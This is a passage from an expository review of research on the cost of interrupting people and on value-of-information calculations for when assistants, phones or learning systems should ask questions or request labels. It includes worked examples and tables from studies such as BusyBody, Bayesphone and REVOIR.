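Their regression predicts the natural logarithm of the lag in milliseconds as 6.197 + 0.38 × level + 0.158 × carryover + 0.077 × difficulty. Each extra level therefore lengthens the lag by about 46%, each step of carryover by about 17% and each step of difficulty by about 8%. The predicted lag is about 0.8 seconds for a boundary at level 1 with nothing to remember and an easy next step, and about 3.9 seconds for one at level 3 with the highest carryover and difficulty.

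The three features explained only 26% of the variance, so Iqbal and Bailey sorted the lags into low, medium and high and trained a small neural network to predict the class. It was right 63% of the time. They compared this with 33% for chance, but always guessing "medium" would have been right 53% of the time.

In a second experiment, twelve other people made collages in Photoshop and designed electronic forms. The network's accuracy on these tasks fell to 53%, and it labelled 5 of the 24 most costly interruptions as low-cost. Its predictions were still informative, since the typical lag rose from 464 milliseconds when it predicted a low cost to 1,012 for medium and 1,702 for high.

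This partly solves BusyBody's circular problem. Iqbal and Bailey had to interrupt people to build the model, but they then applied it to new people and tasks. Somebody still has to break each task into steps by hand, though, and the method suits tasks that people do in a mostly fixed order. It also covers only the boundaries between subtasks, where interruptions are known to be least disruptive.

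### Working faster under more stress

Resumption lag covers only the first moments after an interruption. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, studied whole tasks. They asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager answering a full inbox. Each person answered twelve emails without interruption, twelve with interruptions about human resources and twelve with interruptions on unrelated topics, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The interruptions came from a "supervisor" every two minutes, by phone for half of the participants and by instant message for the other half.

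The researchers subtracted the time spent on the interruptions themselves. What was left was shorter with interruptions than without.

| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors per email | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
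| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People worked about 10% faster when interrupted, without making more errors or being less polite. They wrote slightly shorter emails, which accounts for some of the time saved. They also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Stress rose by between half and two thirds of a standard deviation, a moderate effect and a larger one than the time saving. The researchers left out the time spent on the interruptions, so people didn't necessarily get through the inbox sooner.

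Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. They also note that people may take longer to resume work after each interruption and make up the difference later. That would reconcile their result with Iqbal and Bailey's, but neither experiment tests it. A session of about 20 minutes also doesn't show whether people get used to the stress or whether it builds up over a working day.

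### Whether the measures agree

In this experiment, the working times alone would suggest that interruptions save people time, while the stress ratings alone would suggest that they do harm. Both measurements may be right, because they concern different costs, but an asking policy needs one figure to compare with the value of an answer.

Willingness to pay has the advantage of being in dollars, and it can in principle include time, stress and annoyance together. It can also distinguish a phone call from a silent alert, which a "busy" button cannot. Its weakness is that people don't have to pay the amount they name. A dollar is also worth more to some people than to others, which matters when a system has to choose whom to ask.

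Resumption lag can be measured without relying on self-reports, but it is very short. If someone's time is worth 60 dollars an hour, a lag of 1.7 seconds costs about 3 cents, and the 20 seconds spent on the stock question cost another 33. The BusyBody participant who set a price valued the cost of an interruption while busy at one dollar. The comparison is rough because the people and the interruptions were different. The other 64 cents could reflect stress and lost concentration, or the participant may just have picked a round number.

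The first action after an interruption may also come long before a person has recovered. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites 2024 work by Meyer and colleagues for recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixing and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work. Half an hour is about a thousand times Iqbal and Bailey's 1.7 seconds. A programmer can scroll or click within two seconds of closing a window and still need a long time to remember how the code fits together. For an AI system that interrupts programmers, the choice between measuring time to first action and time to recovery will matter more than refining the probability model.

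Iqbal and Bailey chose lag over ratings partly because a person's rating would probably depend on what the interruption was about. The expected-cost formula weighs the cost of an interruption against the value of the message, which already includes its usefulness, so a rating that reflects usefulness counts it twice. Horvitz and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking people to price only the disruption an alert causes, but it isn't clear that people can separate disruption from usefulness.

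### Questions from AI assistants

Few studies measure the burden an AI assistant's questions place on the person who answers them. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) notes that relatively little work has systematically examined how assistants that speak up unprompted add to users' mental load over long interactions. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for choosing which questions a coding agent should ask but leaves the effect on developers' effort for future work.

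*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), the study most relevant to the formula, had people compare pairs of conversations with an agent. Excluding ties, they judged the questions more burdensome in the conversation with more questions 90.8% of the time, but found that conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. When both conversations had the same number of questions, a score for how worthwhile the questions were matched people's choice of the more tiring conversation 73.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the length of the questions. So a pointless question seems to be more tiring than a useful one of the same length. The formula can allow for this by treating the two as different kinds of disruption, but then the cost of a question depends on its value, and a model of how busy the user is isn't enough to estimate it.

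Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that people spent less time reviewing an assistant's recommendation when it had first asked them clarifying questions, a cost that none of the earlier measures would have picked up. They gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before making its recommendation. These people rated the effort of answering at only 2.8 out of 7, felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the people who hadn't been asked anything.

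Two thirds of the recommendations broke one of the stated requirements, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76% against 61%, and requested fewer changes for reasons of taste. Part of the reduction in their review time was therefore a real benefit, because the recommendations suited them better.

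Suppose one recommendation in ten contains a mistake that costs the user 50 dollars, and a clarifying question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to accept a mistaken recommendation. The question then adds 0.1 × 0.13 × 50 = 0.65 dollars to the expected cost, which could easily exceed the value of the few seconds it takes to answer. The 13 points come from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, and the other figures are invented. The effect might be different where mistakes are rarer than in the experiment. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't tell whether people checked less because they had been asked a question or because the result was tailored to them.

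The participants in that experiment had just sent a request and were waiting for the reply, so the questions didn't interrupt other work. Field studies of AI interruptions also provide little data on recovery time. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) logged 229 unprompted offers of help from a coding assistant to professional developers over five days. The study recorded whether developers took up, dismissed or ignored each offer, and how long they took to respond to suggested code, but not how long they took to resume their work.

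A better test would check whether people resume correctly as well as quickly. *Omo* (2026) proposes one in which people return to small software projects after a short break and again the next day. While they are away, an agent may have asked them something, left a bug half fixed or made a surprising change. To pass, they have to remember the task's goal, describe what has changed and give the agent a sensible next instruction. This test would catch someone who clicks within two seconds but approves the wrong thing.

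Agents can also take up people's attention when they don't ask anything. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day. The agents often ran for a few minutes at a time, and users couldn't predict when they would finish or need input. Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent work, mainly to catch mistakes, and this often felt like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to other work, which tended to scatter their attention. Counting only the questions an agent sends would miss this lost attention, because a person who thinks a question might come has to keep checking for it.

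## Computing what an answer is worth to the task at hand

If a question would cost a busy person 1.80 dollars, a system needs an estimate of the answer's value in dollars to decide whether to ask it. For LookOut, knowing for certain what the user wanted was worth 0.4 on the utility scale. A general method also has to handle partial or mistaken answers and choose among many possible questions.

### The formula

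Decision theorists worked out the calculation in the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out to apply utility and subjective probability to sampling problems in business, and Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). For a question q, the calculation goes like this:

1. Find the action with the highest expected utility given what the system believes now.
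2. For each possible answer y, work out what the system would believe after hearing it, and find the best action under those beliefs.
3. Average the expected utilities of these best actions, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
4. Subtract the expected utility of the best action now.

In symbols,

VoI(q) = Σᵧ p(y|q) × maxₐ EU(a|y) − maxₐ EU(a)

where EU(a|y) is the expected utility of action a after answer y, and maxₐ picks the best action. The system should ask if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of asking. If several questions pass this test, it should ask the one with the largest surplus.

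Suppose a user tells an assistant to book "the usual room" for a meeting. The assistant assigns probability 0.7 to the large room and 0.3 to the small one. Booking the right room is worth 10 and booking the wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant books the large room without asking, the expected utility is 7. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it always books the right room and the utility is 10, so asking is worth up to 3.

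The question is worth less if the answer may be wrong, for instance because the user mixes up the room names. If the user names the right room 90% of the time, the question is worth 2, and at 80% it is worth 1. At 70% it is worth nothing, because an answer of "small" would only make the two rooms equally likely, and booking the large one would still be as good as any other choice.

Leaving aside the drawbacks of asking, an answer's value is never negative, because the system can always ignore it. *Sequential Decisions* gives a matching theorem that waiting for evidence is strictly better when the evidence is free and might change the decision. Waiting can have its own drawbacks, which depend on when in the task the answer arrives. The formula also leaves out whatever a model might learn from the answer about future tasks.

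*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this gain in expected utility from the buying price, the most that someone should pay for the answer. The two match when utility is proportional to money, as in the examples here. They can differ when people are averse to risk, and in that case the paper advises against using the gain in utility to compare information across decisions.

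### Acting first and being corrected

The room example assumes that a wrong booking is final. If the user can fix it, and doing so lowers the value of the outcome by 1, the assistant can book the large room and wait for a complaint. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so a question is worth asking only if it lowers the value by less than 0.3. This limit is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the value lost in fixing it. If fixing a mistake loses 6, the limit is 1.8, and if a mistake can't be fixed, the limit is 3 again.

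This calculation assumes that the user notices every mistake. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had not been asked any questions accepted 39% of faulty recommendations unchanged. If users let that share of wrong bookings through, acting first yields 7 + 0.3 × 0.61 × 9 = 8.65, and a question is worth up to 1.35, more than four times as much as before. An assistant that relies on corrections therefore needs to estimate how often people check its work and how easily they can undo it.

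### Information gain

A common alternative is to ask the question that removes the most uncertainty. Expected information gain measures this as the average fall in entropy, which is 0 when the system is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. This measure does not account for what the system will do with the answer.

Suppose the assistant could also ask what the meeting is about. There are eight equally likely topics, none of which affects which room the user wants. The answer would remove 3 bits of uncertainty, but the assistant would book the large room whatever the topic, so the question is worth nothing. Asking which room the user means removes only 0.88 bits but is worth 3. A system that maximises information gain would ask about the topic first.

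Even a question about the right subject can reduce uncertainty without improving the decision. If the user names the correct room only 70% of the time, the answer removes about 0.1 bits of uncertainty, but as shown above it can't improve the booking.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that the value of information equals the information gain when acting reveals nothing and the reward for a task is the logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the user's true intent. Information gain is therefore the right measure for a system whose only job is to have accurate beliefs, but most assistants also have to act on their beliefs.

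### Bayesphone

*Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) describes an early system that used the formula. This prototype mobile phone decided whether an incoming call should ring or go to voicemail when its owner's calendar showed a meeting. The owner might skip the meeting, so the phone could ask beforehand whether he or she would attend.

The system used two Bayesian networks, trained on 559 of the owner's past appointments and tested on 100 others. One estimated how disruptive an interruption would be in a given meeting and was right 81% of the time. The other estimated the probability that the owner would attend and was right 92% of the time. As with BusyBody, Horvitz and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

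The owner also assigned a dollar cost to sending callers from various groups, such as managers or close friends, to voicemail. A call rang if this cost was higher than the expected cost of the interruption. The phone's log showed how often each group called at different times of the week, so the system could estimate the total cost of the calls likely to come during a meeting.

Suppose a ringing phone costs its owner 4 dollars in a meeting and 1 dollar outside it, and sending a call to voicemail costs 2 dollars. The owner will attend a one-hour meeting with probability 0.6, and colleagues call twice an hour. A ring has an expected cost of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.80 dollars, so without asking, the phone sends both calls to voicemail, at a total cost of 4 dollars. If it asks and the owner is attending, it still sends both to voicemail. If the owner is not attending, it lets both ring, at a total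 cost of 2 dollars. The expected cost after an answer is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.20 dollars, so the answer is worth 0.80 dollars. If asking costs 0.50 dollars, the phone should ask. If colleagues called only once an hour, the answer would be worth 0.40 dollars and the phone should not ask.

A caller whose deferral costs 5 dollars would get through either way, so such calls add nothing to the value of the question. Horvitz and colleagues set the cost of asking to the expected cost of interrupting the owner just before the meeting, which varied with the time of day and what the owner was doing.

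Phones in 2005 were too weak to run these models, so a desktop computer did the calculations in advance. For each meeting, it sent the phone a file that specified whether to ask and which groups of callers could get through after a yes, a no or no reply. To ask, the phone sounded a special tone and displayed the more likely answer for the owner to confirm or change. After three minutes without a reply, it used the policy for no reply.

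Two members of the research team used Bayesphone for four months and reported that it worked well overall, but Horvitz and colleagues did no formal evaluation. Each user set the costs in less than 15 minutes. Bayesphone is meant to save attention, but labelling past appointments to train its models took a lot of it, about two hours.

### Estimating the value with a language model

Bayesphone could ask about attendance and, if the user said yes, about how costly an interruption would be, but it needed a purpose-built model for each question. A language model can estimate beliefs about almost any request and predict how a user would reply to almost any question, without special training. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to fill in every term of the formula except the utilities and the cost.

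Their agent starts with a list of things the user might want or mean, and the model assigns each a probability. The agent then considers a small set of questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no. The model predicts how a user would answer each question under every possibility on the list, and the agent combines these predictions into a probability for each reply. The agent tries adding each possible reply to the conversation, has the model estimate the probabilities again, and finds the best action under the new estimates. It subtracts a fixed penalty per question from the resulting value of information and asks the question with the highest net value, if that value is positive. It repeats the process after each real reply until no question's value exceeds the penalty.

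Dong and colleagues tested the agent in four domains, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind, where a correct guess is worth 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, where a correct diagnosis is worth 10
- choosing among three flights for a user whose earlier choices are known
- shopping online from requests with details such as size or colour removed, where a score from 0 to 1 measures how well the purchase fits

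The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers ran the fixed-number and threshold methods at several settings and picked the best afterwards, an advantage a real system wouldn't have.

A confidence threshold is a poor substitute for the formula because the same threshold can make an agent ask too many questions in one task and too few in another. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent correctly guessed "alpaca" after eight questions. It was only 55% confident, but another question was no longer worth the penalty. An agent with a 90% threshold would have continued to question 17. For a patient with abdominal pain, the threshold agent would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel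 syndrome. The value of another question was still 0.70, so the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but they seem to count small shortfalls as matches. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40 on the animal and medical tasks combined, while their method scored 14.14. Judging by the published accuracies, this score adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis. In the shop at a cost of 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 and their method scored 0.52.

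The larger failures came when questions were expensive. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical tasks.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
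| 0.20 | Never asking | 0 | −0.96 |

With accurate estimates, the agent should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. It did worse at 0.20, which suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions. Overestimating does little harm when the cost per question is near zero, but does more as the cost rises.

Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free, but someone still has to decide that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as an animal and that each question carries a penalty of 0.05. As with LookOut, stating these values lets the agent adjust how much it asks when they change.

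### Including corrections in the calculation

In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the agent's choice ended the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a method that can also compare asking first with acting and being corrected afterward. It treats the user and the assistant as players who share a goal that only the user knows.

REVOIR keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user means. In the question-answering experiment described below, a language model writes five guesses and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then computes two values. The value of asking is the expected result of acting after the user answers, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and replying. The value of acting is the expected result of acting now, plus what a correction would add, minus a penalty for that correction. REVOIR asks only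 if asking has the higher value.

To keep the calculation simple, it sets the probability of a correction to 1 minus the largest weight on its list. For the room booking this is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so acting first is worth 7 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 9.7, as before.

The question-answering experiment used 2,000 ambiguous queries, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, where the title could refer to the 1947 film or a remake. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version the assistant's answer was final, and in the other the simulated user could correct it. The table gives averages per conversation for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The word allowances are the number of words the assistant and the user can each put in a message without a penalty.

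| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, 100 and 50 words | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 400 and 200 words | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, 100 and 50 words | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, 400 and 200 words | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
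| Asking until entropy is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, as expected from the room example. With the larger allowance, the total number of questions and corrections also fell, from 5.57 to 3.85. With the smaller one, it rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.25, because the corrections outnumbered the questions saved. The version that maximised information gain did not reduce its questions in the same way. With the larger allowance and a final answer, it asked over 60% more questions than REVOIR and scored lower.

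The differences in score are small. Answering immediately, without asking questions, scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the correct answer scored 0.619. In the version where its answer was final, REVOIR closed between a third and a half of that gap. The best score in that version, 0.564, came from a method that generated 20 candidate responses at each step and decided by majority vote whether to ask. That method used about 74,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while REVOIR used at most 21,500.

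Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether models would make this trade-off well if they had more time to think. They gave GPT-5.4-mini a standard prompt for reasoning before each action and raised its reasoning effort through five levels. Above the low level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether it had understood the question. They found similar trends in other reasoning models.

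Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the choice by covering several readings of a question in one long answer. When asked about Santa, for example, it listed the actors from four versions. Its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. When the user only needs information, covering several readings can be a good alternative to asking, though it gives the user more to read. An assistant usually can't do this with a booking, because the user would have to pay for two rooms.

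### Preferences in a simulated kitchen

REVOIR's largest gain was in ADAPT, a simulated household where an assistant prepares breakfast for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 70B for users whose preferences were not in the fine-tuned model's training data or in the examples given to REVOIR.

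| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28.6% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asking at every opportunity | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model that knows the user's preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users that the fine-tuned policy had seen in training, REVOIR scored 58.8%, compared with 44.1% for the policy, with about five times fewer questions. In that test, though, the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the preferences of the user being tested, so the 56.0% for new users is the fairer figure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other methods' results from the original ADAPT paper instead of running those methods again.

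Much of the gain also comes from how REVOIR represents its beliefs. The version in the table tracks a separate probability for each preference. Another version uses the same rule for asking but tracks a few complete lists of preferences. With no examples, it satisfied only 33.0% of new users' preferences, compared with 36.8% for a standard reasoning prompt. So a value-of-information rule can be of little use when the beliefs behind it are poor. This experiment did not allow corrections, so it does not compare asking with being corrected.

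### Where the estimates can go wrong

All of these tests used simulated users, which may differ from people in ways that affect the calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 conversations from the question-answering experiment and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of the 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, including six that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. If real users let such answers pass, they will send fewer corrections than the simulated user did, and acting first will work less well than it did in the experiment.

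Inattentive users seem to be less of a problem. When the simulated user gave non-answers such as "I don't remember exactly" to 20% of the questions, REVOIR still had the best score when its answer was final. With corrections allowed, it came within 0.004 of the information-gain version on the smaller model and had the best score on the larger one.

The costs are even less grounded in real data. Dong and colleagues assigned the same cost to every question, regardless of its topic or how busy the user was. In the question-answering experiment, REVOIR assigned no cost to messages within the word allowance, so a short question had no cost even if it interrupted someone. In the kitchen, a question cost only 0.0005. Bayesphone, though older, handled this better because its cost of asking was based on the owner's own figures and changed with the circumstances. Both modern methods could use a better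 cost estimate, and the earlier research on interruptions suggests ways to get one.

Another weakness is that both methods look only one step ahead. They value a question as though the agent had to act as soon as it got the answer, so they can miss the value of asking two questions in a row. Suppose a request has four equally likely readings, the right action is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and a safe compromise is worth 6 under any reading. After one yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, the best guess has an expected utility of only 5, so the agent would still choose the compromise, and the question appears to have no value. A second such question would identify the right action, which is worth 10. If each question lowers utility by 1, asking both would leave the user 2 better off than the compromise, but an agent that looks one step ahead would never ask the first.

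The most serious problem may be that every term in the formula depends on the model's own probability estimates. Dong and colleagues checked how often the model's top guess was correct at each level of confidence. Confidence matched accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where mistakes matter more.

The model must also estimate correctly how much an answer should change its probabilities. For the user who names the right room only 70% of the time, if the model imagines each reply and reports 95% confidence in whichever room the user names, the calculation values the question at 9.5 − 7 = 2.5, when its true value is zero. Correct updating prevents this error because the updated probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, must equal the probabilities before the question. Dong and colleagues re-estimate the probabilities by prompting the model, which does not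 enforce this constraint. Such errors could explain why their agent asked too much when the penalty for asking was high.

REVOIR can overestimate the chance of a correction because it weights each guess by dividing its score by the total of all the scores. A score of 5 means that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts a guess. If one guess scores the maximum of 10 and the other four score 5, the best guess gets a weight of 10/30. REVOIR would then put the chance of a correction at 67%, even though the conversation strongly supports its best guess. Its list of guesses may also omit what the user means. The agent then has no reason to value a question that would reveal the missing possibility, and it may act confidently on a wrong guess.

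## Computing what a label is worth to a model that keeps learning

REVOIR and Bayesphone compute the value of an answer only from how much it improves the task at hand, but an answer stored as a label can also improve the model's later predictions. In *Selective Supervision*, Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007) quantified that benefit so that a system could subtract the cost of the label and decide whether to ask.

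### The cost of errors before and after a label

Their test case was a program that sorts one person's voicemail into two classes, such as calls from people close to the owner and all other calls. Somebody has to listen to a message to label it. The developer sets a dollar cost for each kind of error: R₁₂ for putting a message from class 1 into class 2, and R₂₁ for the reverse. If the model gives an unlabelled message probability p of belonging to class 1, the expected cost of an error on it is about

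(R₁₂ + R₂₁) × p × (1 − p)

With both errors at 10 dollars, this comes to 5.00 dollars when p is 0.5 and 1.80 dollars when p is 0.9. A message that already has a label adds the cost of an error on it times the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. Let J be the sum over all messages. The value of labelling message j is then

VOI(j) = J − [pⱼ × J⁺ + (1 − pⱼ) × J⁻] − C

J⁺ is the sum after retraining with message j in class 1, J⁻ is the sum after retraining with it in class 2, and C is the cost of the label. The label isn't known in advance, so the formula weights the two sums by the probabilities the model currently assigns to the two classes for j. The program requests a label for the message with the highest value, retrains and repeats. It stops when the highest value falls below zero.

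Suppose a 30-second message costs 0.30 dollars to label. Three similar messages each have p = 0.5, and the label would either raise p to 0.6 for all three or lower it to 0.4 for all three. Either way, the expected cost of an error on each falls from 5.00 to 4.80 dollars. The label is worth getting because it saves 0.60 dollars on those three messages alone, more than the 0.30 dollars it costs.

The expression p × (1 − p) treats the program as if it picked a class at random, choosing class 1 with probability p. A program that always picks the likelier class has an expected cost of only $1.00 when p is 0.9. The formula therefore gives some value to a label that would move a message from 0.9 to 0.85 or 0.95, even though the message stays in the same class either way. Like the question about the meeting's topic, this label is worth nothing for that message unless later labels build on it.

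All of this depends on having a usable p when the model has seen only a handful of labels. Kapoor and colleagues used Gaussian process classification, which keeps a probability distribution over the possible classifiers instead of settling on one. In the linear case,

p = Ψ(m / √(v + 1))

where m is the average classifier's score for the message, v is the variance of that score across the possible classifiers, and Ψ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a score of 1 and no disagreement, p is 0.84. If v is 3, the same score gives only 0.69, so a message unlike the labelled ones gets a less confident prediction. The price is computation, because the formula requires two retrainings per candidate. With 205 unlabelled messages, that means 410 before the first question, so Kapoor and colleagues replaced full retraining with a quick approximate update.

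They also acknowledged that the stopping rule can end labelling too early. A pair of labels may be worth its cost even when no single label is, just as one yes-or-no question looked worthless in the example with four readings of a request.

### Results on voicemail

The data were 207 messages one person had received over eight months. The program used the time of the call, the length of the message, and features such as pauses, pitch and speaking rate, but had no access to the words. Kapoor and colleagues set the cost of a label at one cent per second of message and the cost of any error at 10 dollars. Each run started with one labelled message per class and added 20 more. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

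| Question about the message | Accuracy, by value | Accuracy, at random | Total cost, by value | Total cost, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caller close to the owner? | 72.9% | 67.8% | $518.50 | $635.00 |
| Is it from a mobile phone? | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632.20 | $727.60 |
| Is it urgent? | 53.2% | 53.2% | $899.50 | $913.00 |

For close callers, the gain of 5.1 percentage points means about nine fewer errors on the 185 messages left unlabelled, which accounts for $94 of the $116.50 saved. Selecting messages by value made no significant difference for urgency, and Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to classes that the features could not separate. They report that on the close-caller and mobile-phone tasks, selecting by value also beat asking about the message with the least certain prediction and asking about the message likely to change the model most.

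Their artificial data show why a rule based only on uncertainty can choose badly. When the two kinds of error cost the same, and so do the two labels, the most valuable points to label lie at the boundary between the classes, where uncertainty is highest. When one kind of error costs ten times as much as the other, the most valuable points are still near the boundary but probably belong to the class that is more costly to misclassify.

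The voicemail experiment tests how well the formula ranks messages. It leaves the stopping rule untested, because every run added exactly 20 labels.

### How many later decisions a label serves

Kapoor and colleagues counted savings over the 207 messages in the collection. A program in daily use also classifies messages that have yet to arrive, so its labels are worth more. Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* (2007), added this to the calculation. They wanted BusyBody to decide for itself when to send a probe. Its value of probing is

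VOP = k × Δ − C

where k is the number of future decisions that the calculation covers, Δ is the average saving per decision from having the label, and C is the cost of the interruption.

Interrupting the person in the earlier example, who had a 30% chance of being busy, had an expected cost of 1.30 dollars. If a label saves 0.02 dollars per decision, it repays that cost after 65 decisions. A system with 30 decisions left would lose 0.70 dollars by asking, and one with 500 left would gain 8.70 dollars. If the chance of being busy is 80%, the expected cost is 1.80 dollars, which the label repays after 90 decisions.

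A label is worth more when it improves more of a model's later decisions. A system that will be used for a long time should therefore ask a lot at the start, and one that is about to be replaced should stop asking. Developers pay for comparisons to train a reward model for the same reason, since one model may score a great many outputs.

The weak point is that both k and Δ are forecasts. Δ is what the label saves now, and multiplying it by k assumes that the saving lasts. If next week's labels would have taught the model the same thing, this week's label saves money for only a week. If the user changes jobs, the label may save nothing or do harm.

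Kapoor and Horvitz tested the value-based rule on two weeks of BusyBody data from a program manager and a software developer. They set the penalty for a probe at 8 if the user was busy and 1 if the user was free. For the program manager, the rule made 6 probes and reached 67.9% accuracy, while probing whenever the model was unsure took 88 probes and reached 66.7%. For the developer, the value-based rule reached 92.3% with 3 probes, and the uncertainty rule reached 80.8% with 24. After subtracting the penalties, the value-based rule gained 100 in utility for the program manager and 66 for the developer, while the uncertainty rule lost 371 and 79.

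Those losses are unsurprising for a rule that ignores the burden of a probe. The accuracy gaps would also amount to only one case for the program manager and three for the developer if the test sets had 81 and 26 cases, which fits the reported percentages.

Research on labelling whole datasets uses the same reasoning to decide when to stop. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) compares the expected gain from more labels with their cost. In *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, Ishibashi and Hino (2021) instead propose stopping when one more label can change the model's error by no more than the annotation cost. *Hitting the Target* (2021) bases the decision on the price of a label, the price of an error and the number of predictions expected over the model's lifetime, all supplied by the developer. If 500 more labels at 0.50 dollars each raise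 accuracy from 90% to 91%, and an error costs one dollar, the labels pay for themselves after 25,000 predictions, so a company that expects only 5,000 should stop earlier.

### Spending on the case or on the model

A system with a limited budget may have to choose between learning more about the current case and improving its model. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Kapoor and Horvitz weigh both options in a single decision. For example, a doctor with a difficult patient could order another test, or have someone complete the records of earlier patients and retrain the diagnostic model. The second option may spare the patient a painful or risky procedure.

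One method scores each missing item, whether it belongs to the current patient or to a past case, by dividing the expected fall in uncertainty about the diagnosis by the item's cost. A test on lymph-node samples from 48 people hid a quarter of the data and compared several policies for acquiring it. The policy that could acquire either kind of information reached high accuracy at a fairly low cost. A policy that could only acquire information about the current patient did worse than choosing items at random, because the labels of past cases were so informative.

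The score is an information gain, so it can favour facts that would not change any decision. Kapoor and Horvitz chose it because it does not require stating the value of a correct diagnosis and the cost of a medical test in the same units. They note that the value of information applies when someone can state both in dollars.

### Forgetting old cases and recalling them

A label can also lose its value. A user may answer "busy" to every BusyBody prompt in the month before a product launch. After the launch, the same pattern of typing and window switching may occur on a relaxed afternoon, and the old labels then mislead the model. BusyBody had no signal for a product launch, so it could not learn to distinguish the two periods.

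Kapoor and Horvitz, in *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*, a conference paper from 2007, proposed letting the system set such labels aside. The system keeps a short buffer of recent moments and computes J, the expected cost of errors, on those moments only. This time J counts only the error that the classifier's choice risks, which removes the oddity in the voicemail formula. Two more values follow from it:

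value of forgetting a case = J with the case − J without it

value of recalling a case = J without the case − J with it

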